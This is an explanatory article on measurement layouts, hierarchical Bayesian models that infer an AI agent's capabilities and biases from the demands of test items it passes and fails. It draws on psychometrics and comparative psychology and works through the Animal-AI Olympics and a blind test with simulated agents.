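# Measurement layouts: inferring what an AI system can do from the demands of the tasks it passes and fails

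## Why average scores do not reveal capabilities, and what psychological testing offers

A measurement layout is a statistical model of one AI system. It links the demands of each test item and the system's abilities to whether the system passed or failed. Researchers fit the model to a system's results, then use it to explain those results and predict how the system will do on new items. John Burden, Konstantinos Voudouris, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, introduced the method in 2023 and revised their paper in October 2025. It grew out of an effort to bring methods from psychology into AI evaluation, where researchers usually summarize a system by its average score on a benchmark, a standard collection of test items.

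Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena whose tests come from experiments on animals and small children. In one kind of test, a reward rolls behind a wall, and the agent, a program that steers a body around the arena, has to go and get it. If the agent drives off in another direction, it may lack object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. It may also have object permanence but lose track of the reward after a few seconds, or remember the right location but be unable to steer around a wall. The agent scores zero in each case, and averaging over hundreds of tests does not separate these causes, because every failure counts the same.

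Other items could show why the agent failed. If it also fails when the wall is transparent, the problem was probably navigation rather than the hidden reward. If it succeeds when the reward has been out of sight for one second but not for ten, memory is the more likely cause. Research on measurement layouts uses the term "triangulation" for working out which ability is missing by comparing results on items with different demands.

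Performance is a system's score on particular test items, whereas a capability is a latent (not directly observed) property that determines how high a demand the system can meet. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, call capability intrinsic because it should stay the same when an evaluator swaps in easier or harder tasks. AI researchers often blur the two. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, has "capabilities" in its full title, but Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, comments on his home page that "we do not measure capabilities (only performance) there despite the title!"

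*Not a Number* (2022), by Ryan Burnell and several of the people who later built the layouts, describes an agent that reaches the reward in half of 100 navigation trials. If the evaluator adds 1,000 easy trials, with the reward directly in front of the agent, and the agent passes them all, its success rate climbs to about 95%, though it navigates no better than before. The same paper describes two self-driving cars with similar success rates. The first drives almost perfectly in clear weather but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The second copes with fog but crashes now and then, seemingly at random. An operator can keep the first car in the garage on foggy days, but has no similar rule for avoiding the second car's crashes.

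Splitting a benchmark into categories and reporting a score for each gives more detail, but each score still depends on which items happen to be in the category. As Tešić and colleagues point out, scores of 30% in one category and 80% in another do not show that a system is stronger in the second if the categories differ in difficulty. Category scores also carry over to a new test only if its items fall into the same categories with the same spread of difficulty.

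Hernandez-Orallo grants, in slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, that an average score predicts performance in deployment well when the problems met there come from the same distribution as the test items. A general-purpose language model doesn't meet that condition, though a factory camera that inspects one product under one lamp comes close.

### What psychologists infer from a table of scores

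Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for over a century, and most of their statistical tools start from a table. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which wrote a textbook on measurement in AI, calls this table the response matrix. It has a row for each system and a column for each item, and each cell holds that system's result on that item.

Factor analysis looks for columns that rise and fall together. If people who do well on vocabulary tests also do well on reading tests, and neither goes with skill at rotating shapes, the analysis posits one hidden variable behind the verbal tests and another behind the spatial ones. In symbols, the score of test-taker *i* on test *j* is a weighted sum of a few factors plus error:

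x_ij = λ_j1 f_i1 + λ_j2 f_i2 + … + e_ij

The f's are the test-taker's factor values. The λ's, or loadings, express how strongly each test depends on each factor. The researcher estimates both from the data, then looks at which tests load on each factor and gives it a name, such as "verbal ability".

In structural equation modelling, the researcher starts with a diagram rather than the data, drawing which hidden variables affect which scores and which affect one another. The researcher then checks whether the correlations implied by the diagram match those in the data. Such a diagram can represent memory as contributing to reading comprehension, which plain factor analysis cannot do. Measurement layouts also start with a diagram of the structure.

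In their usual form both methods work on test totals, so they inherit the trouble with item mix. Item response theory (IRT) goes down to single items. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, on one common scale:

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is σ(0) = 0.5. When ability is two units above difficulty, it is about 0.88, and when ability is two units below, about 0.12. The formula shows how the 30% and 80% in the earlier example could come from a single level of ability, with the whole difference due to the difficulty of the items. A system with ability 0 would succeed about 30% of the time on items of difficulty 0.85 and about 80% of the time on items of difficulty −1.39.

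In principle, IRT therefore separates capability from performance. But nobody knows the item difficulties beforehand, so the method estimates them together with the abilities from the full table of right and wrong answers. It treats an item as hard if few test-takers pass it, and a test-taker as able if it passes hard items.

### How far the populational objection goes

The Cambridge group objects that all of these methods are populational, meaning that they need data from many test-takers and place each one relative to the others. A single system provides no correlations between columns to analyse. IRT also fails with only one row, because it has to estimate a difficulty for every item, plus the system's ability, from one right or wrong answer per item.

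Testing many systems does not remove the difficulty. The ADeLe Team, a group that includes Burden and Hernández-Orallo and builds rating scales for the demands of language-model tasks, explained why in a 2026 statement. Factor analysis finds abilities through differences between test-takers. If all the models of a generation share a capability, it explains none of the variance between them, so the analysis will not extract it, even if every item depends on it. The analysis will also miss a capability that nearly all of them lack. The team notes that published analyses of language models have variously found one, two and three factors. It attributes this disagreement to changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Some of it may instead arise because the number of factors to keep is partly the analyst's choice.

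The two-factor result comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI. It reports that a single "General Capability" dimension dominates the data, because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. This dimension reflects how models develop as much as what is inside any one of them. Similarly, a battery of school tests given to children aged five to fifteen will show a strong general factor, most of which is age. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that a single factor can be inadequate when the population changes, in this case by adding human baselines to Epoch's one-number index. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. One number cannot produce both orderings, so the post uses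 four skill axes instead.

Factor analysis is also criticized for treating the factors it extracts as real capabilities. Psychologists have argued over this since at least 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without any general ability, from tests that each draw on many small, independent elements. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to measurement layouts, because labeling a node "memory" before seeing the data does not make it a real capability. In both cases, the evidence has to come from predictions that could have failed.

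The objection is weaker than it looks when applied to IRT. IRT needs a population to calibrate the items, but once the difficulties are known, anyone can estimate a new test-taker's ability from that test-taker's answers alone, which is how computerised school tests work. The ADeLe Team also objects that IRT scales shift as new models and benchmarks enter the data. The scale is indeed indeterminate, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty does not change IRT's predictions. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* chapter lists the standard solutions, which are to make the values sum to zero or to fix an anchor. A sum-to-zero scale does shift when the set of models or items changes, but an anchored scale holds some values constant, so new models can be placed on the existing scale. For AI, though, anchors become less useful over time, because anchor items leak into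 training data or become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from another.

Psychometrics also has models that do much of what the layouts do. In 1973 Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model, which replaces each item's free-standing difficulty with a weighted sum of the item's features:

difficulty of item *i* = q_i1 η_1 + q_i2 η_2 + … + c

Here q_ik is how much of feature *k* the item contains, η_k is how much that feature adds to difficulty, and c is a constant. Fischer applied the model to calculus problems, using the differentiation rules each problem required as its features. Explanatory IRT, which Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson brought together in a 2004 book, extends the idea to include features of test-takers as well as items. For a single test-taker, Fischer's model becomes an ordinary logistic regression of passes on item features, so fitting it doesn't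 require a population of test-takers.

Fischer's sum is compensatory, however, meaning that strength on one feature offsets weakness on another. The hidden-reward item does not work like that, since perfect memory does not help an agent that cannot get around the wall. In 1980, the psychometrician Susan Embretson (then publishing as Susan Whitely) proposed a model that multiplies the probabilities of completing each component of a task. Suppose an agent's memory exceeds what an item demands by 2.2 units and its navigation falls short by 2.2. Adding the two margins gives σ(0), an even chance of success. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, which is much closer to the truth for an agent stuck behind a wall. In 1984, Embretson combined this model with Fischer's, so that item features predicted the difficulty of each component.

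Another related method is the cognitive diagnosis model, which education researchers use to identify which skills a pupil has mastered. An expert fills in a table, the Q-matrix, recording which skills each item requires. In the best-known version, a pupil who has every required skill passes except for an occasional slip, and a pupil who lacks even one passes only by guessing. The output is a list of skills mastered and not mastered, which is close to what someone debugging an agent wants. But the models usually represent skills as all-or-nothing, and researchers normally estimate the slip and guess rates from a large number of pupils.

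So psychometrics usually measures individuals relative to a population, but some of its models do not. Measurement layouts add a particular combination of features. As Tešić and colleagues note, the demands are observed, whereas ordinary IRT has to estimate difficulty. An evaluator can see from an item how far away the reward is or how long it stays hidden, and can use that scale to measure one system's capability without reference to any other system. The capabilities are graded, and the diagram can make some depend on others. It can also include biases, such as a tendency to turn left, and unreliability. However, the analyst has to choose the features and the formulas that combine them, instead of estimating difficulties from the data as in ordinary IRT.

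Tešić and colleagues go further and argue that even a logistic regression on item features cannot capture capability, because its coefficients change with the distribution of test items. This seems too strong as a general claim. If the regression formula is correct, a different mix of items changes the precision of the estimates but does not bias them. The coefficients do shift with the mix when the formula is wrong, and an additive formula is wrong whenever a task requires all of several skills at once. That is a good reason to model the structure of the task, but a measurement layout with the wrong structure has the same problem.

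### Diagnosing one subject by varying the task

The method's other source is animal cognition and developmental psychology, where researchers often have only a few subjects, or one. In *Cognitive Psychology for AI Evaluation*, Voudouris retells a case from the Victorian naturalist George Romanes, in which a cat learned to open a door by jumping at the handle, pressing the thumb-latch with a paw and pushing against the doorpost with its hind legs. The cat may have understood how the latch worked, copied people it had watched, or found the trick by trial and error.

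One successful opening cannot show which of these accounts is correct, but they predict different results when the door changes. A cat that understands latches should be able to open a slightly different one, while a cat that learned by trial and error will probably fail. A cat that associates the action with the colour of the door might fail if the door is repainted. Comparative psychologists design their experiments around such contrasts, and they can interpret the result without comparing the cat with other cats.

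The same approach works on language models. In one test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, a story describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A character reads the label without looking inside, and the model is asked what the character believes is in the bag. Several models answered correctly. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and models still answered that the character believed it held chocolate. Those models are long out of date, but the reasoning behind the test still holds. Their success on the original story had looked like an understanding of beliefs. The new version changed the right answer without making the story much harder, so their failure on it showed that the ability was narrower than that.

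Variations also guard against evaluators' habit of assuming that humanlike behavior means what it would mean in a person. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses photographs of a smiling baby, a smiling monkey and a smiling robot. The baby is probably happy, but the expression signals terror in monkeys, and the robot is programmed to smile in response to a human face.

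Animal researchers rarely combine thousands of such contrasts in one calculation, but machine-learning benchmarks supply items by the thousand. RECOG-AI, a project that ran from 2021 to 2023 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, aimed to bring the two together. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *RECOG-AI* page lists an evaluation framework based on cognitive capabilities, a protocol for reinterpreting existing benchmarks in those terms, and a new benchmark built on Animal-AI. *Not a Number* (2022) marks each item with features that should affect difficulty, such as the size of the reward, and features that should not, such as its colour, then plots an agent's success against them. The features were chosen from theory about the task, whereas psychometrics usually derives its constructs from test-takers' answers. The measurement layouts of 2023 turned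 those plots into a model that infers capabilities. In February 2024, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues taught the method in a half-day tutorial connected with AAAI, one of the large AI conferences.

### The case for a science of evaluation

All of this requires results for individual items, which AI researchers have seldom published. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that they should. Their main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same system would score much higher if tested only on light-skinned faces. They also cite a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results, though that is weak evidence of current practice.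 By 2023, some benchmarks already released results item by item, including HELM, which tests language models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues have since argued, in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, that failures of validity will remain intractable without such data.

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to break results down by features that plausibly affect performance, and to publish every result along with the annotations for every item. They acknowledge that annotation is laborious and that anyone who divides the data finely enough will find patterns that are due to chance. They recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible, using many varied items, and correcting for the number of comparisons. Measurement layouts raise the same problems earlier, because researchers cannot fit a layout to items without annotations.

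They also want benchmarks whose tasks vary systematically. Test sets are usually random samples of a large dataset, so they have the same gaps and coincidences as the whole. If every distant reward in a test set is also small, no statistical method can establish whether an agent fails because of distance or size. A battery built for measurement deliberately varies such features independently. The measurement layouts paper adds that this battery should be separate from the training data, which can be huge and unannotated.

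The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark that has very stable scores and takes its items from a popular tutorial site. The top models are the ones whose training data included that site, so the scores, though reproducible, measure memorisation of particular solutions.

This benchmark lacks what psychologists call construct validity, which means that a test measures what its users take it to measure. The best evidence on how benchmarks fare by this standard is a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, *Measuring What Matters*, in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmarks define what they are testing, choose their tasks and score the answers, and only 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models. The review supports this criticism of benchmarks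 but does not single out measurement layouts as the solution, and clearer definitions and ordinary statistics would fix many of the faults it lists. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes the more basic argument that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on some theory of what capability is, and ought to state it.

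*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) keeps the populational approach and tries to repair it. Factors extracted from benchmark scores often stand in for model size, which is the school-age problem again. In the paper's "structured capabilities" model, size therefore influences a set of hidden capabilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores, with allowance for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, it fitted better than ordinary factor models after adjustment for complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling laws, which forecast performance from size alone. It takes far less work than a layout because it needs no annotation of items and the leaderboard data already exist. But it learns about capabilities from the differences among many models and works with whole benchmarks, so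 it could not determine why one agent drove away from a reward behind a wall.

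## Building and fitting a measurement layout

An evaluator also needs an agent's results on other items to find out why it drove away from a hidden reward. Suppose navigation, memory and object permanence are each either present or absent in an agent. Before testing, each has a 50% chance of being present, independently of the others. The agent passes an item with probability 0.95 if it has every ability the item requires, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. The hidden-reward item requires all three abilities, and the agent fails it.

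If the agent has object permanence, there is a one-in-four chance that it also has the other two abilities, so its probability of failing is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.725. If it lacks object permanence, its probability of failing is 0.95. Both cases were equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(object permanence | failure) = 0.725 / (0.725 + 0.95) ≈ 0.43

The failure lowers the probability of object permanence only from 0.50 to 0.43, and it lowers the probabilities of navigation and memory by the same amount. If the agent then passes an item that requires only navigation, the probability of object permanence falls only to about 0.35, because poor memory could still explain the failure. If the agent also passes an item that requires both navigation and memory, the probability of object permanence falls to about 0.09, while navigation rises to 0.99 and memory to 0.91.

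These probabilities also predict new results. The agent has about a 9% chance of passing another item that requires all three abilities, and an 86% chance of passing one that requires only navigation and memory. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) calls inference from results to abilities "bottom-up" and inference from abilities to new results "top-down". The paper's layouts do both with graded abilities and many more items.

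### Choosing demands, biases and units

A measurement layout is a directed acyclic graph (boxes joined by arrows that never loop back) that connects a system's cognitive profile and a task item's meta-features to the system's performance on that item. The cognitive profile consists of the system's capability levels, its biases and its robustness, meaning how far unexplained noise affects its results. Meta-features are the item's observable properties. The evaluator knows the meta-features and has to infer the profile. Intermediate boxes represent unobserved quantities, such as the chance that the agent would reach the reward if it could see it. A linking function is the formula that calculates a box's value from the values of the boxes that point to it.

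Building a layout starts with listing every feature of the task that could demand more of some capability. The conference tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) uses addition as an example. Sums with more digits are usually harder, but 111111111 + 333333333 is easy because the digits repeat and there is nothing to carry. A layout that included only the number of digits would rate this sum as hard as 316184915 + 269435716. A language model that got the first right and the second wrong would then look unreliable, when it may just be bad at carrying.

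The list should also include possible biases, which are responses to features that shouldn't matter. A bias toward the right, for example, helps when the reward is on the right and hurts when it is on the left, whereas more of a capability always helps. If the evaluator leaves out a demand or a bias, its effects will distort other estimates or show up as noise.

Next, the evaluator ties each demand to a measurable meta-feature, so that the capability has the same unit as the demand and can be measured without comparing agents. If the distance to the reward is in metres, so is navigation ability. An agent with an ability of 20 metres should nearly always reach rewards much closer than that, reach about half of those at 20 metres, and miss those much farther away. The units can be awkward. In a layout for object permanence, Burden and colleagues multiply the time a reward stays hidden by the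 number of places it could be, so the ability is in seconds times positions. The hardest items also limit the range of abilities that can be measured. If the longest distance in a battery is 20 metres, the evaluator cannot distinguish an agent that can manage 30 from one that can manage 50.

### Choosing the formulas

The basic linking function is close to the one in IRT:

P(success) = σ(capability − demand + bias)

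The logistic curve σ makes the change from failure to success gradual. It is also differentiable, which the fitting algorithm needs because it follows slopes.

The choice of unit affects how steep the curve is. With an ability of 20 metres and a reward 10 metres away, the margin is 10 and σ(10) is almost 1. In kilometres the margin is 0.01, and σ(0.01) is about 0.50. The evaluator therefore has to choose a scale factor that suits the unit or estimate one from the data. Burden and colleagues allow linking functions to rescale their inputs.

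Some demands, such as lava on the floor, are either present or absent. For these, the object-permanence layout uses 1 − (1 − a) × b, where a is the agent's probability of coping with lava and b is 1 if there is lava and 0 if there isn't. Without lava, the formula gives 1, so this demand cannot cause a failure.

When a task requires several abilities at once (they are non-compensatory), the evaluator multiplies their success probabilities, as in Embretson's model. When either of two abilities is enough, a sum is a better choice. This choice affects how the evaluator interprets a failure. If a task requires both sight and navigation, an agent that fails may be weak in only one, but if either would have been enough, the failure is evidence against both.

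A generalised mean covers the cases in between:

M(a, b) = ((a^p + b^p) / 2)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the generalised mean is the ordinary average, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5. With p = 10 they give about 0.84, close to the stronger ability, and with p = −10 they give about 0.11, close to the weaker one. Generalised means are also a smooth substitute for the maximum or minimum.

The evaluator then adds noise by mixing the formula's probability with a constant:

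P(pass) = (1 − noise) × P(success) + noise × constant

Without a noise term, one careless failure could distort the whole profile. At a margin of 5, the logistic curve gives a failure probability of 0.7%, so a failure there would pull the capability estimate down sharply. If the model assumes that 10% of results are coin tosses, the failure probability rises to 5.6%, and the same failure is much less surprising. But a high noise estimate does not show that a system behaves randomly, because the noise term also covers failures whose cause is missing from the layout.

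Finally, each element of the profile needs a prior, a probability distribution for its value before the evaluator has seen any results. Burden and colleagues generally use flat priors for capabilities, spread evenly over the range of the demand, so that the results mostly determine the estimates. When there are few results, a flat prior still affects the estimate, which starts in the middle of the scale and stays near there until the evidence moves it.

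### Sampling the profile and predicting new items

Fitting the layout means finding the posterior, the probability distribution over profiles once the results are in. For a profile θ and a set of items *i*:

P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ p_i^(y_i) × (1 − p_i)^(1 − y_i)

Here y_i is 1 if the system passed item *i* and 0 if it failed, and p_i is the layout's predicted probability that a system with profile θ passes the item. A profile scores well if it makes the observed passes and failures likely.

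To turn these scores into probabilities, the evaluator would have to divide them by their total over all possible profiles. That total is an integral that usually has no exact solution. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing it by moving from one profile to another so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The visited profiles then approximate the posterior.

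Burden and colleagues wrote their layouts in PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian models, and used its No-U-Turn Sampler. This algorithm follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves instead of taking a random walk, and ends each move when the path starts to double back. Tešić and colleagues recommend it for layouts because it tunes its step size and path length automatically. Burden and colleagues ran two chains for each system, discarded 1,000 tuning steps from each and then drew 1,000 samples. They wrote each layout once and fitted it separately to every system.

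For each capability, the mean of the samples is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty. To predict whether the system will pass a new item, the evaluator puts the item's meta-features into the formulas, calculates the probability of passing under each sampled profile, and averages these probabilities. The prediction therefore reflects the uncertainty about the profile.

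### What "hierarchical" means here

Burden and colleagues call layouts hierarchical Bayesian networks because some abilities depend on others. In the object-permanence layout, the formula multiplies the agent's chance of inferring where a hidden reward is by its chance of remembering that location. An agent that is good at inferring the location but has a poor memory will therefore still do badly.

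Statisticians usually use "hierarchical model" in a different sense, for a model in which related quantities, such as a language model's success rates on different topics, come from a shared distribution, so that the data on all of them can improve each estimate. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, applies this approach to AI evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), particularly where an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. If a language model answers four out of five questions correctly on one topic but about 40% on similar topics, HiBayES would put its success rate on the first topic somewhere between 40% and 80%, because five questions are weak evidence.

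The approach is useful when tests are expensive. According to AISI's *HiBayES* announcement, a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The institute analysed, for example, several language models on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks on which the models tended to succeed either every time or never. A statistical model that allowed for this extra variation fitted better than one that treated the attempts as coin tosses. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the framework to pool the differences between full runs of 2,000 trials and shortened ones, in order to study whether ending evaluations early changes their conclusions.

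HiBayES gives better estimates of performance and reports their uncertainty, but it groups questions by topic or benchmark, which does not show which capability caused a failure. An evaluator could combine it with a measurement layout. Lalor and colleagues' tutorial lists layouts as usable with or without data from a population of systems. Giving several systems' capabilities a shared distribution would help when each system has taken few items, though each system's profile would then depend partly on the other systems' results.

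### The Animal-AI Olympics layout

In the Animal-AI Olympics, an open competition, entrants built agents and trained them in arenas they designed themselves, and the organisers then tested the agents. Burden and colleagues took 69 items that required only simple movement towards a visible goal, and fitted a layout to each of 68 entrants without knowing anything about how the agents worked.

The layout has four meta-features. Distance to the reward runs from 0 to 5.3 in the arena's units. Size demand runs from 0 for the largest reward to 1.9 for the smallest. "Behind" is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to the left or right, and 1 if it is behind. "Side" is −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right. The profile contains navigation ability, visual ability, a left–right bias and a noise level, which enter three formulas:

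navigation performance = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

visual performance = σ(visual ability − size demand)

P(pass) = (1 − noise) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise × ν

The layout treats a reward behind the agent as 1.5 times as far away, since the agent first has to turn around. It multiplies the two performances because every item requires both. The constant ν is 1 minus the entrant's overall success rate. The two abilities and the noise have flat priors, and the bias has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

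The inferred profiles of seven entrants, as means with standard deviations, were:

| Entrant | Success rate | Vision (0–1.9) | Navigation (0–5.3) | Right bias | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trrrr | 99% | 1.85 ± 0.08 | 4.79 ± 0.41 | −0.13 ± 0.86 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Juohmaru | 54% | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.14 ± 0.85 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.32 ± 0.40 | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 0.23 ± 0.80 | 0.22 ± 0.16 |
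| daydayup | 52% | 0.74 ± 0.46 | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.08 ± 0.98 | 0.48 ± 0.20 |
| sparklemotion | 36% | 0.59 ± 0.45 | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.01 ± 0.81 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Thursday | 30% | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 0.71 ± 0.50 | 1.14 ± 0.76 | 0.06 ± 0.06 |
| MadStorks | 28% | 0.32 ± 0.27 | 0.39 ± 0.33 | 0.19 ± 0.79 | 0.08 ± 0.06 |

An easy item for Juohmaru might have a reward of size demand 0.4 straight ahead at distance 1. With the mean values and no side effect, navigation performance is σ(2.50 − 1) = 0.82 and visual performance is σ(0.92 − 0.4) = 0.63. Their product is 0.51, and with noise the probability of passing is 0.74 × 0.51 + 0.26 × 0.46, or about 0.50. A hard item might have a reward of size demand 1.5 behind the agent at distance 4, which counts as 6 units away. Navigation performance then falls to σ(−3.5) = 0.03 and visual performance to σ(−0.58) = 0.36. The probability of passing is about 0.13, nearly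 all of it from the noise term.

Juohmaru's actual results follow this pattern, with more failures as rewards get smaller and farther away. Sparklemotion's results do not, and its profile has low abilities and more noise. The same formulas give sparklemotion 0.33 on the easy item and 0.20 on the hard one, so difficulty matters much less. Its apparent advantage over Juohmaru on the hard item comes from ν, which gives a weaker agent a higher constant. If ν were the success rate itself, which seems more natural, the formulas would give sparklemotion 0.11 on the hard item and Juohmaru 0.15.

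The printed formulas have a larger problem with strong entrants. Visual ability cannot exceed 1.9, so visual performance cannot exceed σ(1.9) = 0.87 even for the largest reward, yet Trrrr, the winner, passed 99% of the items. For Juohmaru, the formulas give only 0.61 on the easiest possible item, which is hard to reconcile with its average of 54% over all 69 items. Either the fitted model used a steeper curve than the published one, or it underrated the better agents. For entrants that passed 20% to 70% of the items, the model did predict results on held-out items better than the entrants' own success rates did.

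A profile can distinguish systems with similar scores. AirbrainNM and daydayup each passed about half the items, but AirbrainNM has the higher estimate for vision and daydayup the higher one for navigation. A plot of daydayup's raw results supports this, since its success depended more on the size of the reward than on its distance. But the estimates are rough. The flat prior on navigation has a mean of 2.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53, and Juohmaru's results moved these only to 2.50 and 1.08. Juohmaru's visual estimate moved even less. Because the layout multiplies the two abilities, a failure on a small, distant reward could be due to either one, and 69 results leave much of that ambiguity unresolved.

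Noise can also hide a pattern that the layout cannot represent. The entrant y.yang passed 70% of the items, but its failures ran diagonally across a grid of reward size and distance. In the layout, the chance of success can only fall as rewards get smaller or farther away, so the layout treats some of these failures as noise.

Side bias may explain Thursday's failures. Thursday and MadStorks had similar success rates and visual estimates, but Thursday has a higher navigation estimate and a much stronger bias to the right. For a reward one unit away, which counts as 1.25 units, Thursday's navigation performance is σ(0.71 − 1.25 + 1.14) = 0.65 if the reward is on the right and σ(0.71 − 1.25 − 1.14) = 0.16 if it is on the left, where the bias works against it. The corresponding figures for MadStorks are 0.34 and 0.26. If this explanation is right, Thursday steers better than its score suggests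 but often turns the wrong way.

The evidence for the bias is weaker than it looks from these figures. Thursday's estimated bias is only 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and its navigation estimate overlaps with that of MadStorks. For most entrants, the standard deviation of the bias is between 0.7 and 1, only slightly smaller than the prior's, so the 69 items provided little information about the bias. Burden and colleagues also describe the entrant Koozyt_Hiperdyne as strongly biased to the left, but its estimate is −0.78 ± 0.98. Mirrored pairs of items would test for bias better. Each pair would have a reward of the same size at the same distance, on the left in one item and on the right in the other.

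## Checking whether the inferred capabilities are right

Nobody knows how well the 68 Olympics entrants see or steer, so Burden and colleagues could check the entrants' profiles only indirectly. They held out 20% of the items at random, fitted each entrant's layout to the rest and predicted the held-out results, repeating this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of a pass and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. For entrants that passed 20% to 70% of the items, the layouts predicted results better than the entrants' average success rates did.

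That range covers 33 entrants, about half the field. Eleven of them each passed 26% of the items and have nearly identical profiles, so they may be copies of one starter agent. If so, there are fewer than 33 independent successes. A profile can also predict well but be wrong about why an agent fails, so Burden and colleagues needed agents whose abilities they already knew to check the inferred abilities.

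### A blind test on hidden rewards

The researchers simulated agents because training real ones to chosen levels of ability would have been extremely difficult. They split into two teams. Team A designed 30 agents and generated their passes and failures on 2,188 items. Team B received the results without the designs, built a measurement layout and tried to infer what each agent could do. Both teams knew the test battery well.

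Each simulated agent is just a rule for generating results, such as "pass with probability 0.95, or 0.1 if there is lava", and was never run in an arena. The test can therefore show whether the inference from results to abilities works, but not whether real agents have abilities of this kind.

The items came from O-PIAAGETS, a battery of object permanence tests in Animal-AI:

- In the cup tasks (598 items), a reward drops into one of three enclosures. The agent has to climb the right ramp to reach it and cannot come back from a wrong one.
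- In the grid tasks (430 items), the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- In the chick tasks, which come from a study of day-old chicks, the reward rolls away and the lights go out. When they come back on, the reward is behind a wall.

Each family includes control items in which the reward stays visible, and another 521 items test basic movement. Only 586 items require object permanence: 359 cup tasks, 191 grid tasks and 36 chick tasks. The paper lists 1,195 chick controls, but that many would put the total well above 2,188. About 600 chick controls would fit both that total and the simulated agents' pass rates.

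Team A designed four types of agent. The five "reference" agents were one that passed everything, three that passed at fixed rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, and one that approximated random wandering. Eleven "Achilles heel" agents had object permanence but also a specific weakness, such as trouble with lava or small rewards, or a bias to one side. Twelve "context-specific" agents passed some families of tasks and did badly on others. Two "fraudsters" lacked object permanence but went to the place where they had last seen the reward.

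Team B's layout had seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava. It also had a left–right bias and a noise level.

### How much Team B recovered

Burden and colleagues judge that Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. The team identified all five reference agents and most of the Achilles heels. Agent 6, for example, passed 95% of items without lava and 10% of items with it, and the layout estimated its lava ability at 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The large battery also made it easier to estimate side bias, which the 69 Olympics items had hardly measured. For agent 12, which Team A had biased to the right, the side bias estimate was 6.3 with a standard deviation of 0.34.

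But the 75% depends on lenient grading. The method failed on both fraudsters, and the reference and Achilles heel agents together make up only 53% of the 30 agents. Reaching 75% means counting six or seven of the context-specific agents as correct, although the paper describes their recovery as partial.

A second check compared the estimates with the true values, after rescaling each capability to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the root-mean-square error for all 30 agents and for the 13 that Team A built using only features in Team B's layout.

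| Capability | All 30 agents | 13 agents built from modelled features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Flat navigation | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

For comparison, guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of about 0.29 if the true abilities were spread evenly over the scale, and 0.5 if they were all at the ends. The overall errors for object permanence and platforms are therefore not small. Both fell by about half when the layout had the right features. The error for vision rose and the error for memory barely changed, but with only 13 agents, one or two bad estimates could account for that. The true values are also less exact than they look, because Team A defined most agents by pass rates, which someone had to convert into positions on a scale.

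As a third check, Burden and colleagues fitted the layouts to 80% of the items and used them to predict the agents' results on the other 20%. The layout's predictions had a better Brier score than the agent's average success rate for 21 agents, the same score for four and a worse one for five. Two of the four ties were agents that had the same chance of passing every item, so no prediction could beat their average in the long run.

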